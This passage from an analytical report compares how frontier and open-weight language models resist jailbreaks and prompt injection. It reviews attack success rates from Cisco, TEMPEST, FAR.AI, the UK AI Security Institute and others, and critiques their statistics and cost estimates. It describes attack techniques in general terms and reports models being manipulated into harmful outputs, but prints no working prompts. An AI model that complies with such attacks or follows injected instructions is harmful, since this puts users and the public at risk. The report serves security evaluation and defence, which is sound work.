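or ±2.9 points. But there were about five attacks in each conversation, and these probably had the same harmful aim. The May report counts roughly five attacks per model in most categories, and Cisco's earlier study tried five strategies on each of 96 aims. If a model treats one aim leniently, several of the five attacks on it are likely to succeed.

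To allow for this, statisticians multiply the margin by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of attacks per conversation, about 4.8, and ρ measures how far attacks in the same conversation succeed or fail together. If ρ is 0, the attacks are independent and the margin stays at ±2.9 points. If ρ is 1, all the attacks in a conversation have the same outcome, so the test contains only as much information as 97 independent attacks and the margin grows to about ±6.3 points. A ρ of 0.3 would give ±4.2.

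The next table applies both extremes to the differences between pairs of models. A difference is clear if it is larger than its margin.

| Multi-turn comparison | Difference (points) | Margin if attacks are independent | Margin if each conversation has one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.3 | ±3.8 | ±8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.0 | ±4.4 | ±9.6 |
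| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 | 13.5 | ±4.8 | ±10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Grok, reasoning off | 15.0 | ±5.0 | ±10.9 |
| Grok, reasoning on and off | 44.8 | ±5.4 | ±11.8 |

The three larger differences hold even under the most pessimistic assumption. The study doesn't establish which model was the most resistant in conversation, because Nova 2 Lite's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't hold even under the most favourable assumption. The multi-turn difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 depends on the assumption, so on its own it is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 is easier to jailbreak. However, SC Media reports a single-turn rate of 3.6% for Opus 4.6, which is also higher than Opus 4.5's 2.19%, so Opus 4.6 may really be slightly easier to jailbreak.

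In the worst case, none of the eight models with rates between 7.89% and 16.20% clearly differs from the others. The last column is probably too pessimistic, because the models faced the same bank of attacks and an unusually easy aim would tend to raise all their rates together. Still, treating these eight models as one group makes more sense than ranking them.

The clustering also affects how much an attacker can gain by trying again. If the five attacks in each conversation shared an aim, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11.16% could mean that at least one attack succeeded for anywhere from about 11% to 54% of the aims.

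### What Cisco's percentages apply to

The rates are for models without added guardrails, except for any provider filters that Cisco could not switch off. Chang said in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that guardrails reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers have since obtained information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns. Protections can also work well, and newer models can be harder to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000.

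Conley and Chang also chose their prompts partly for their high success rates, so a rate of 11% doesn't mean that 11% of real attacks would work. Not every success is a serious danger either, since the single prompts covered profanity as well as hate speech. A developer that deliberately lets its model swear would get a worse score for it.

Conley and Chang used the success labels already in Cisco's data and did not judge the replies again. They rely on Cisco's separate methodology to explain how automated and human checking were combined. The ranking would mostly hold if the labels were wrong equally often for every model, but not if the judge misread one developer's typical style of refusal, as OpenAI's automatic grader had done with some of Claude's replies.

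Cisco also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In its summary of the study, it argues that if no model is safe by itself, companies need monitoring and guardrails around it, and it mentions its own product, AI Defense. Cisco sells protection for every model, so it benefits if they all look vulnerable, but it has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over Google. Its conflict of interest is therefore a better reason to doubt the overall level of the attack success rates than the differences between models.

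### Cisco's earlier test of open-weight models

The May study extended *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), which Cisco had published six months earlier. The earlier study tested eight open-weight models with 1,024 single prompts each and with multi-turn attacks. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old and fairly weak model, both to write the multi-turn attacks and to judge the replies.

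| Model | Single-turn success (%) | Multi-turn success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97 | 92.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70 | 87.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70 | 86.18 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07 | 79.65 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35 | 54.20 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42 | 48.36 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.35 | 39.66 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33 | 25.86 |

On average, single prompts succeeded 13.11% of the time and multi-turn attacks 64.21%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but the rates in the table put it between 1.7 times for Gemma and 8.5 times for Phi-4. Against five of the eight models, more than half of the multi-turn attacks worked. An attacker evidently didn't need a state-of-the-art model to write them.

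Chang and colleagues give 499 as the total number of multi-turn conversations across all eight models, but it is more likely the number for each model. Five strategies on each of 96 aims would make 480 conversations for one model and 3,840 for eight. The published rates for individual strategies are also too finely graded to come from samples of about a dozen conversations, the number a total of 499 would give for each strategy on each model.

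The closed models in the May study had a multi-turn rate of 27.5% when averaged in the same way, less than half that of the open-weight models. This fits the idea that closed models are generally harder to jailbreak, but the two studies may not have used equally strong attacks. Rates also vary widely within each group, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning did worse than the open-weight GPT-OSS 20B.

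Both studies link these differences to developers' priorities. Chang and colleagues suggest that models from companies focused on capabilities had larger gaps between the two tests, and they cite Google's Gemma 3 1B as an example of a stronger emphasis on safety. The later results don't fit this well, because another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, had the largest increase of all 15 closed models.

Gemma's small size is a more convincing explanation. With only about one billion parameters, it may have been too weak to follow a long manipulation or to produce the harmful material at the end. Single-prompt attacks worked on it slightly more often than on the average model in the study, which doesn't suggest unusually firm refusals.

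### A stronger automated attacker

Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, tested whether TEMPEST, a published automated attack, still worked on newer models. In December 2025, he ran it against ten models from eight developers, using the same 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, for each model. The abstract's figure of 1,000 harmful behaviours is the total number of tests, not the number of different requests.

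For each request, the attacker could hold several conversations of up to five turns, and Young counted the request as a successful jailbreak if any conversation succeeded. Of the experiment's 97,501 queries, 31,208 went to the models under attack, and the rest went to the models that wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The last column of the table shows the number of queries each attacked model received, divided by 100.

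| Model | Parameters (billions) | Requests lost (%) | Messages sent per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 100 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 100 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 | 99 | 7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 | 99 | 24 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 97 | 13 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671 | 96 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 | 78 | 80 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 | 73 | 80 |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 | 55 | 43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1,000 | 42 | 28 |

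Overall, 839 of the 1,000 tests ended in a successful jailbreak. Two of the models had also been in Cisco's first study, and both did worse against TEMPEST. The jailbreak success rate rose from 79.65% to 99% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 39.66% to 78% for GPT-OSS 20B. A higher rate would be expected, because the TEMPEST attacker needed only one success from several conversations, whereas Cisco scored each conversation separately. GPT-OSS 20B was clearly the more resistant of the two in both studies.

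Mistral Large 3 complied after about one message per request, so we can learn almost nothing from its result about the effect of a longer conversation. The result does show that a capable attacker could succeed with a single prompt nearly every time. The attacker's persistence made a difference for the models lower in the table.

Larger models were not more resistant. Attacks succeeded on all 100 requests against both the smallest model and one of the largest, and Young found a correlation of only −0.12 between size and attack success rate. With only ten models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.55, and differences between developers could easily hide an effect of size. The two GPT-OSS models make a fairer comparison because they share a developer. The larger one has more than five times as many parameters, but their attack success rates differ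 by 5 points, which is well within the margin of error.

The 13-point difference between MiniMax M2 and Kimi K2 Thinking is also within the margin of error, which is about ±14 points at 100 requests per model. Kimi K2 Thinking received only 28 messages per request, while each GPT-OSS model received about 80. It would be expected to receive more than they did, because it resisted more often and the attack stopped as soon as it succeeded. A more persistent attack might therefore have succeeded against Kimi K2 Thinking more often than the 42% measured.

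DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged the replies and was one of the ten targets. As a check, Young had a second model, Llama Guard 3, judge a random sample of 500 conversations. The two judges agreed on 78.8% of them. Only DeepSeek flagged a harmful reply in 74 cases, and only Llama Guard did in 32. Young argues that DeepSeek's strictness strengthens the findings, but if it counted too many successes, the models were safer than the results in the table imply. Overcounting wouldn't explain a difference as large as the one between 42% and 100%.

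The test is a limited measure of the worst dangers because the JailbreakBench requests cover misinformation, hate speech, violence, crime and privacy, but leave out highly technical dangerous information. Young also counted a harmful reply as a successful jailbreak even if it included disclaimers. A model that readily writes a fake news story with a warning might still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent.

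### Turning reasoning on

The largest change within a single model came from switching on reasoning. In the Cisco study, this lowered the multi-turn success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.30% to 43.47%, and the single-prompt rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. The attacker's odds of success fell by about 90% in conversation and 40% on single prompts. Conley and Chang conclude that developers should publish the safety effects of such settings, because customers may otherwise choose the faster option without knowing it is less safe.

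Young found a similar difference between Kimi K2, where the attack succeeded on 97 of the 100 requests, and Kimi K2 Thinking, where it succeeded on 42. Moonshot released K2 Thinking as a separate model with further training, which may have included more safety training. Young still treats the comparison as controlled because the two models have the same architecture and number of parameters. The Grok result is stronger evidence about the effect of reasoning, because Conley and Chang describe Grok as one model with a setting changed.

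Reasoning did not make either model safe. Grok with reasoning on had the third-highest multi-turn attack success rate of the 15 configurations in Cisco's test. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale reasons at greater length than ordinary V3.2 but was much easier to jailbreak with fixed prompts. The effect of reasoning probably depends on whether the developer has trained the model to use it to recognise manipulation, and on whether the attacker targets it. Young cites an attack on reasoning that reduced refusals from 98% to below 2%.

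## How much effort it takes to break each model

FAR.AI estimates how many dollars it takes to find a universal jailbreak, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measures how many hours of expert work it takes. An attack success rate doesn't show this effort.

### FAR.AI's search

For the first edition of FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues tested the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half asked for specific technical information without stating a purpose, and the other half were less technical but openly malicious.

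Requests without a jailbreak hardly ever worked. The team sent each of the 360 requests to every model ten times and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies complied. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini answered one each, and Grok answered 15.

The team collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are basic framings that carry the harmful request, and the other 44 are additions such as encodings, personas and follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. From them, software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, designed another 500.

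Running 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the team filtered out weak attacks early. It tried each attack on eight requests from a domain. If the attack worked on at least four, the team tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, the team ran it on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that worked on at least 54 of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

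| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

An attack counts once in the table even if it was universal in several domains. The difference between Grok and Gemini is too large to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals for the share of random attacks that worked are about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini.

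Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. Upgrading Grok had mixed results. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, about as many or more of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, and random search produced more universal jailbreaks on it overall.

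Random search produced no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four flagship models. Filters are a likely reason, because every company's system blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model wrote anything. Claude's system blocked every plain request in all five domains. Outside biology, Gemini's blocked almost nothing, and Grok's blocked little except in chemistry.

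The automated judge may also have undercounted successful biology attacks. When the team compared it with human labels on 600 replies, it had missed 20 of the 60 successful biology jailbreaks. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only 67%, below the 75% bar. The errors can't be quite that uniform, because ten biology attacks passed on Grok 4.3. Still, the finding that no biology attack passed on Grok 4.5 or Gemini is less certain than it looks.

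Across all domains, the judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed ones, so the published counts are probably too low. Missed successes are unlikely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. The team also read 100 replies each from GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 and, after rechecking the disputed ones, found no successful jailbreaks.

### What an expert added

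Timm and colleagues say expert guidance found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. The expert's set was only half as large, so the improvement per attack was even greater. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a twelvefold increase. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%, about a 26-fold increase.

An attacker with that red-teamer's knowledge would need an average of 1.3 attempts to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and 2.2 for Gemini. The $58 and $278 figures therefore apply to an unusual attacker, who has FAR.AI's software but doesn't know which techniques tend to work.

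The expert's attacks also worked in three or more domains much more often than random attacks did. They mostly did best where random attacks had done best. Across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise makes attacks on known weak points more effective but doesn't uncover different ones. However, the expert had to use the same 67 techniques as the software and spread the attacks evenly over the same 23 framings, so a high correlation isn't very surprising. An expert free to invent new techniques might well find other weaknesses.

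### From a success rate to a price

The $58 and $278 figures are simple averages. FAR.AI divided what it had spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok, $58 × 63 implies total spending of about $3,650, or $3.65 for each of the 1,000 attacks. For Gemini, $278 × 18 implies about $5,000, or $5.00 per attack. The calculation can then be written as

average cost = spending per attack ÷ share of attacks that are universal

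Grok 4.5: $3.65 ÷ 0.063 ≈ $58

Gemini 3.1 Pro: $5.00 ÷ 0.018 ≈ $278

Each successful attack on Gemini costs 4.8 times as much as one on Grok. This is mainly because a smaller share of attacks on Gemini worked, which accounts for a factor of 3.5. The cost of querying the models has a modest effect, with spending on each attack 1.4 times as high for Gemini.

FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested. That overstates the result, because an attack needed to be universal in only one domain to count, and none was universal in biology. The statement also gives $24 for cyber alone. A single domain can cost less than the total because it accounts for only part of the spending, and because an attack that works in several domains counts in each of them.

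A simple average is a poor guide to what a real attacker would spend, since most attackers would stop after finding one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries candidate attacks one at a time and stops at the first reliable one:

expected cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates per success × duplicate factor

The attacker first tries a candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Survivors get a full test of 103 requests, including the first eight. That is enough to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker attack and an 80% chance of recognising the stronger one. If a share s of candidates survives the first check, the average number of queries per candidate is

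8 + 95s

With one candidate in ten surviving, that comes to 17.5 queries instead of 103.

To get the number of candidates per success, Timm and colleagues estimate each candidate's chance of passing both tests and divide the number of candidates by the sum of these chances. If 1,000 candidates have chances that add up to 50, the attacker should expect to try about 20 candidates for each success.

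The duplicate factor raises the cost if the successful attacks are variations on one idea. The overlap between two attacks is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any that every attack uses. Suppose two equally successful attacks use three techniques each and have two in common. Four techniques appear in total, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The effective number of successes is then

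2² ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 1.33

instead of 2, and the cost goes up by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.33 = 1.5.

How closely the successful jailbreaks resemble each other probably tells us more about how hard the model would be to repair than about the effort needed to find a first jailbreak. Someone who tries the candidates in random order will reach a success just as soon whether or not the successful ones are similar. The similarity would matter later, if the developer blocked one technique and all its variations stopped working too.

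With these adjustments, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs between $102 and $206 depending on the domain, and one for Gemini between $307 and $581, leaving out biology. Cyber, listed in the launch statement as Grok's weakest domain at $24, becomes its most expensive at $206. The choice of method can reverse the order of the domains. But Grok remained cheaper to break than Gemini, and Gemini cheaper than the other two models, under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

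### No successes in 1,000 attempts

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol there is no success rate to divide by. If a share p of all possible attacks were universal, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The search therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of the attacks in FAR.AI's collection are universal. Because the collection contains more than 100 million combinations, roughly 300,000 or more could still be universal. The expert's 500 failures are further evidence of resistance, but they don't lower this limit in any simple way because the expert didn't choose the attacks at random.

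At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker would try about 330 candidates before finding one that works. FAR.AI's lower bound for the cost of this search is $14,200, or about $43 per candidate.

That price looks too high, for two reasons. The bound is exactly the same for all four models, including the biology results for Grok and Gemini, even though the models don't cost the same to query. FAR.AI apparently didn't use each model's own price. The bound also stays at $14,200 whether or not the attacker makes the cheap eight-request check first, while for Grok the check reduces the median cost from $925 to $164. So the bound seems to assume that nearly every candidate goes on to the full 103-request test. Against a model that resists everything, most candidates would fail the first check and cost only eight queries. At the same price per query, the bound would then be

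$14,200 × 8/103 ≈ $1,100

This affects FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking the models varied by more than a hundredfold. The next table shows how the comparison changes with the method. Its second and third rows give medians over the five domains.

| Method | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimum ratio to Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | $58 | $278 | above $14,200 | 245 |
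| One jailbreak, with the eight-request check | $164 | $393 | above $14,200 | 87 |
| One jailbreak, full test of every candidate | $925 | $3,300 | above $14,200 | 15 |

The last row is the fairest comparison because it includes the cost of the full test for every model. By that measure, Claude and GPT cost at least 15 times as much to break as Grok and at least about 4 times as much as Gemini. The true ratios could be far higher, since nobody knows what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for the two stronger models this way, or whether the collection contains one. The evidence that they are harder to break is strong, but the "more than a hundredfold" figure is partly a result of how FAR.AI calculated the bound.

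### The Minimal Standard and Google's objection

FAR.AI published its list of techniques as part of a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date protections, so that attackers cannot reliably get detailed help in the five domains with any known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques. Other companies already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks, so Timm and colleagues argue that a developer who fails the standard could have prevented the failure with better engineering.

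Passing means much less, and the launch statement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks because each one requires a long search against the live model, which would have been too expensive for hundreds of requests. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that passed.

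Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told a journalist that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He added that Google tests for severe misuse and uses several layers of protection.

Shah's objection is a good reason not to treat the number of successful attacks as a measure of danger. Timm and colleagues checked whether replies were detailed, relevant and actionable, but not whether they were correct, so a confident but useless recipe for a nerve agent could count as a success. They reply that, in recent research, more capable models lose little ability when jailbroken. They also excluded trivial harms, so swearing and rude jokes don't inflate Gemini's score. An attack had to work on three quarters of a domain's requests to count, so the 231 successes are hard to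 dismiss as minor lapses. The objection also doesn't explain why the same attacks failed on two competing models.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Google helped to found, has since published a draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It rates each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Capability gain matters most, and a jailbreak scores zero on it if existing tools would have served the attacker equally well. FAR.AI's results help show how easy a jailbreak is to find and how widely it works, but reveal little about capability gain. The Forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments.

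### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its red team attacks a model until it finds a universal jailbreak, and uses the time this takes as a rough measure of resistance. Unlike FAR.AI's software, the team adapts its attacks and can invent new methods.

In a talk on 1 December 2025, Davies reported that his team at the institute had jailbroken every model it had tested. He said one model took about 10 minutes to break, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

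The two times measure somewhat different work, because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew. The 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing that attack. The comparison is still realistic, since criminals can use public attacks too. But if someone published a working attack on the second model, breaking it might also take 10 minutes, at least until the developer blocked the attack.

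Resistance also varied within a single model by type of request. Davies's team needed about five hours to break one model's protections against a narrow set of biological requests, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The times varied less between companies, ranging from about 30 minutes to about five hours for their latest models. FAR.AI also found that biology was the hardest domain on Grok and Gemini. A model's reputation for resisting jailbreaks may therefore depend mostly on what people have asked it for.

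These are all single, rounded figures, and Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". A skilled team gets faster with practice, and luck can turn a five-hour search into a two-hour one. Luck probably doesn't explain a gap as wide as 10 minutes to seven hours, but a gap of five hours to seven would mean very little.

According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Some open-weight models are easy to break with prompts alone. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reports that one attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 45 minutes to develop and succeeded 99.6% of the time.

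### Whether smarter models are harder to break

Davies argues that greater intelligence is not the main reason models have become harder to jailbreak, though people in the field once hoped that smarter models would see through the tricks. His evidence comes from a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which people attacked many models in a variety of situations. He compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

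More capable models tended to resist better, but only slightly. Differences in GPQA score accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Similarly, model size was barely related to resistance in Young's test of ten models.

Davies concludes that the large gains came from deliberate investment, such as extra training and separate systems that flag harmful conversations. The weak correlation shows that capability explains little, but not that investment explains the rest, since Davies didn't compare the companies' spending. GPQA is also an imperfect measure of capability, as he acknowledges, and a noisy measure makes any correlation look weaker than it is. The difference between domains is better evidence for his view, because companies had worked hardest on the biological requests. A model is equally intelligent whether it's asked about viruses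 or fraud, so intelligence alone can't explain why one set of protections took 30 times as long to break as another.

### How "none found" and "all broken" fit together

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two leading models, while the institute had broken every model it tried. The institute's figures predate both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results would be compatible even if the models were the same, because the methods differed. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks fixed in advance and then stopped, whereas the institute's experts kept changing their attacks until something worked. A model that takes such a team seven hours to break could easily withstand all of FAR.AI's attacks.

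An attacker could pay less than FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200. A specialist who charged $200 an hour and needed seven hours, as the institute's team did for the harder of its two models, would cost $1,400, about a tenth as much. Few people have the skills, which offers some protection, but a well-funded group could hire someone who does.

FAR.AI's own staff don't regard the strongest systems as unbreakable. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, earlier models from the two companies that did best in 2026. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), published five days after the leaderboard's launch, states that developers' safeguards "are not robust". Gleave, who is FAR.AI's chief executive, was pessimistic about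 defence until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, but has become more hopeful, partly because of how well OpenAI's and Anthropic's current systems resist requests about weapons of mass destruction.

Claude Fable 5 had already had trouble with jailbreaks before FAR.AI tested it in mid-July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported a jailbreak soon after the model's June release, and Wilson (2026), in *The state of the art in AI model jailbreaks*, described several people getting around at least some of its restrictions. That is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic may also have fixed the problem by July, since companies can usually block a jailbreak once they know about it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out. Results for a hosted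 model therefore apply only to the protections in place at the time of the test.

An attacker doesn't always need a universal jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of FAR.AI's technical cyber requests without any attack, in at least one of ten attempts. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits public bodies for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused the testers at first, then gave them information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to rank the chatbots, but they show that a few useful answers can be much easier to get than a method that works on 75% of a domain.

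All four companies have released newer models since FAR.AI's July tests. Gray Swan included several of them in a public tracker of AI risks and found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. FAR.AI's fixed attacks don't apply that kind of pressure, so the top rankings could be quite different if a later edition of the leaderboard included adaptive attacks.

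## Where the rankings agree and where they clash

In jailbreak comparisons that cover several companies, Anthropic's models usually rank first or tie for first, OpenAI's are close behind, and Google's and xAI's do clearly worse. This order appeared repeatedly between 2025 and mid-2026, although the tests used different models and attacks. It doesn't hold for indirect prompt injection, and it can change between jailbreak tests depending on the topics of the requests or what counts as a successful attack.

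### The developers side by side

The newest results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. iAfrica reports its main prompt-injection figures. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives an earlier set of injection results, Anthropic's figures for a Gray Swan benchmark.

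The table puts these beside the comparisons from 2025 and earlier in 2026. Lower is better throughout, but the numbers measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Another developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, 2025: risk score, fixed prompts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 14.09 | o1, 21.69 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66.29 | – | DeepSeek-R1, 78.05 |
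| Tong and colleagues, 2026: fixed attacks | Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.07% | – | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 1.73% | – | DeepSeek-V3.2, 9.60% |
| Ford and colleagues, 2026: attacks in two languages | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 11.3% | GPT-5, 14.7% | – | – | Pixtral Large, 41.2% |
| Conley and Chang, May 2026: single prompts | Claude Opus 4.5, 2.19% | GPT-5.4, 2.74% | Gemini 3 Pro, 18.10% | Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on, 23.98% | Nova 2 Lite, 34.05% |
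| Conley and Chang, May 2026: conversations | Claude Opus 4.5, 11.16% | GPT-5.4, 24.68% | Gemini 3 Pro, 73.35% | Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on, 43.47% | Nova 2 Lite, 7.89% |
| Timm and colleagues, July 2026: universal jailbreaks among 1,500 attacks | Claude Fable 5, 0 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 249 | Grok 4.5, 448 | – |
| The Space Lab, August 2026: injection, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5, 2.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.0% | – | – | – |
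| Gray Swan, November 2026: biological jailbreaks, one attempt | – | GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.9% | Gemini 4 Neon, 6.2% | – | – |
| iAfrica, December 2026: injection, 15 attempts | – | – | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | – | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |

The most dependable of these results is that Gemini models, at least up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, resist jailbreaks less well than Claude and GPT models. Scale AI's expert prompts, Cisco's conversations and FAR.AI's combined techniques all worked far better on Gemini than on the other two. But Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave unsafe replies to fewer than 2% of the fixed attacks that Tong and colleagues used.

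The order of Anthropic and OpenAI is less certain. Claude Opus 4.5 was clearly ahead of GPT-5.4 in Cisco's conversations, but the two were nearly tied on single prompts, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either company's model. Comparing different models can also reverse the order, as on Scale AI's leaderboard, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet has about twice the risk score of o1.

In Cisco's conversations, whether Google or xAI ranks higher depends on whether Grok 4.1 Fast has reasoning turned on. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro much more often than against Grok with reasoning on, but less often than against Grok with reasoning off.

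Open-weight models tend to come last, and iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found them generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. But two tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached nearly opposite results. Maple and colleagues found that it gave fewer unsafe replies when attacked than when not. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked on V4-Pro unchanged.

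Averaging could explain much of this clash. The MLCommons rates are averages over 11 attacks. If one attack worked on every request and the other ten never did, the average would be 1/11, or about 9%, which is lower than the 11.08% of unsafe replies that the eight systems gave with no attack. A model can therefore have a good average and still be vulnerable to anyone who knows the right attack. MLCommons may also have left out the jailbreak that FAR.AI used.

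The covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office can't be used to rank the models. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* explains that the office labelled the four chatbots A to D without naming them, and gave each only one of two tasks. Each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours.

### Resistance to hidden instructions

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of a model whose resistance to jailbreaks didn't carry over to injection. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, but The Space Lab reports that injections hijacked it 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The defences against the two kinds of attack probably differ. For example, a filter for questions about nerve agents wouldn't stop an assistant from following an instruction on a web page to forward someone's emails.

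Google's results show the same pattern, though less conclusively. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest injection rates in Gray Swan's tracker, with Anthropic's models close behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro was easy to jailbreak in July, but Google may have strengthened the next generation against both kinds of attack. In Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests, jailbreaks still worked on Gemini 4 Neon two to four times as often as on GPT-6.2 Astra. Argon is a different model from Neon and might do better.

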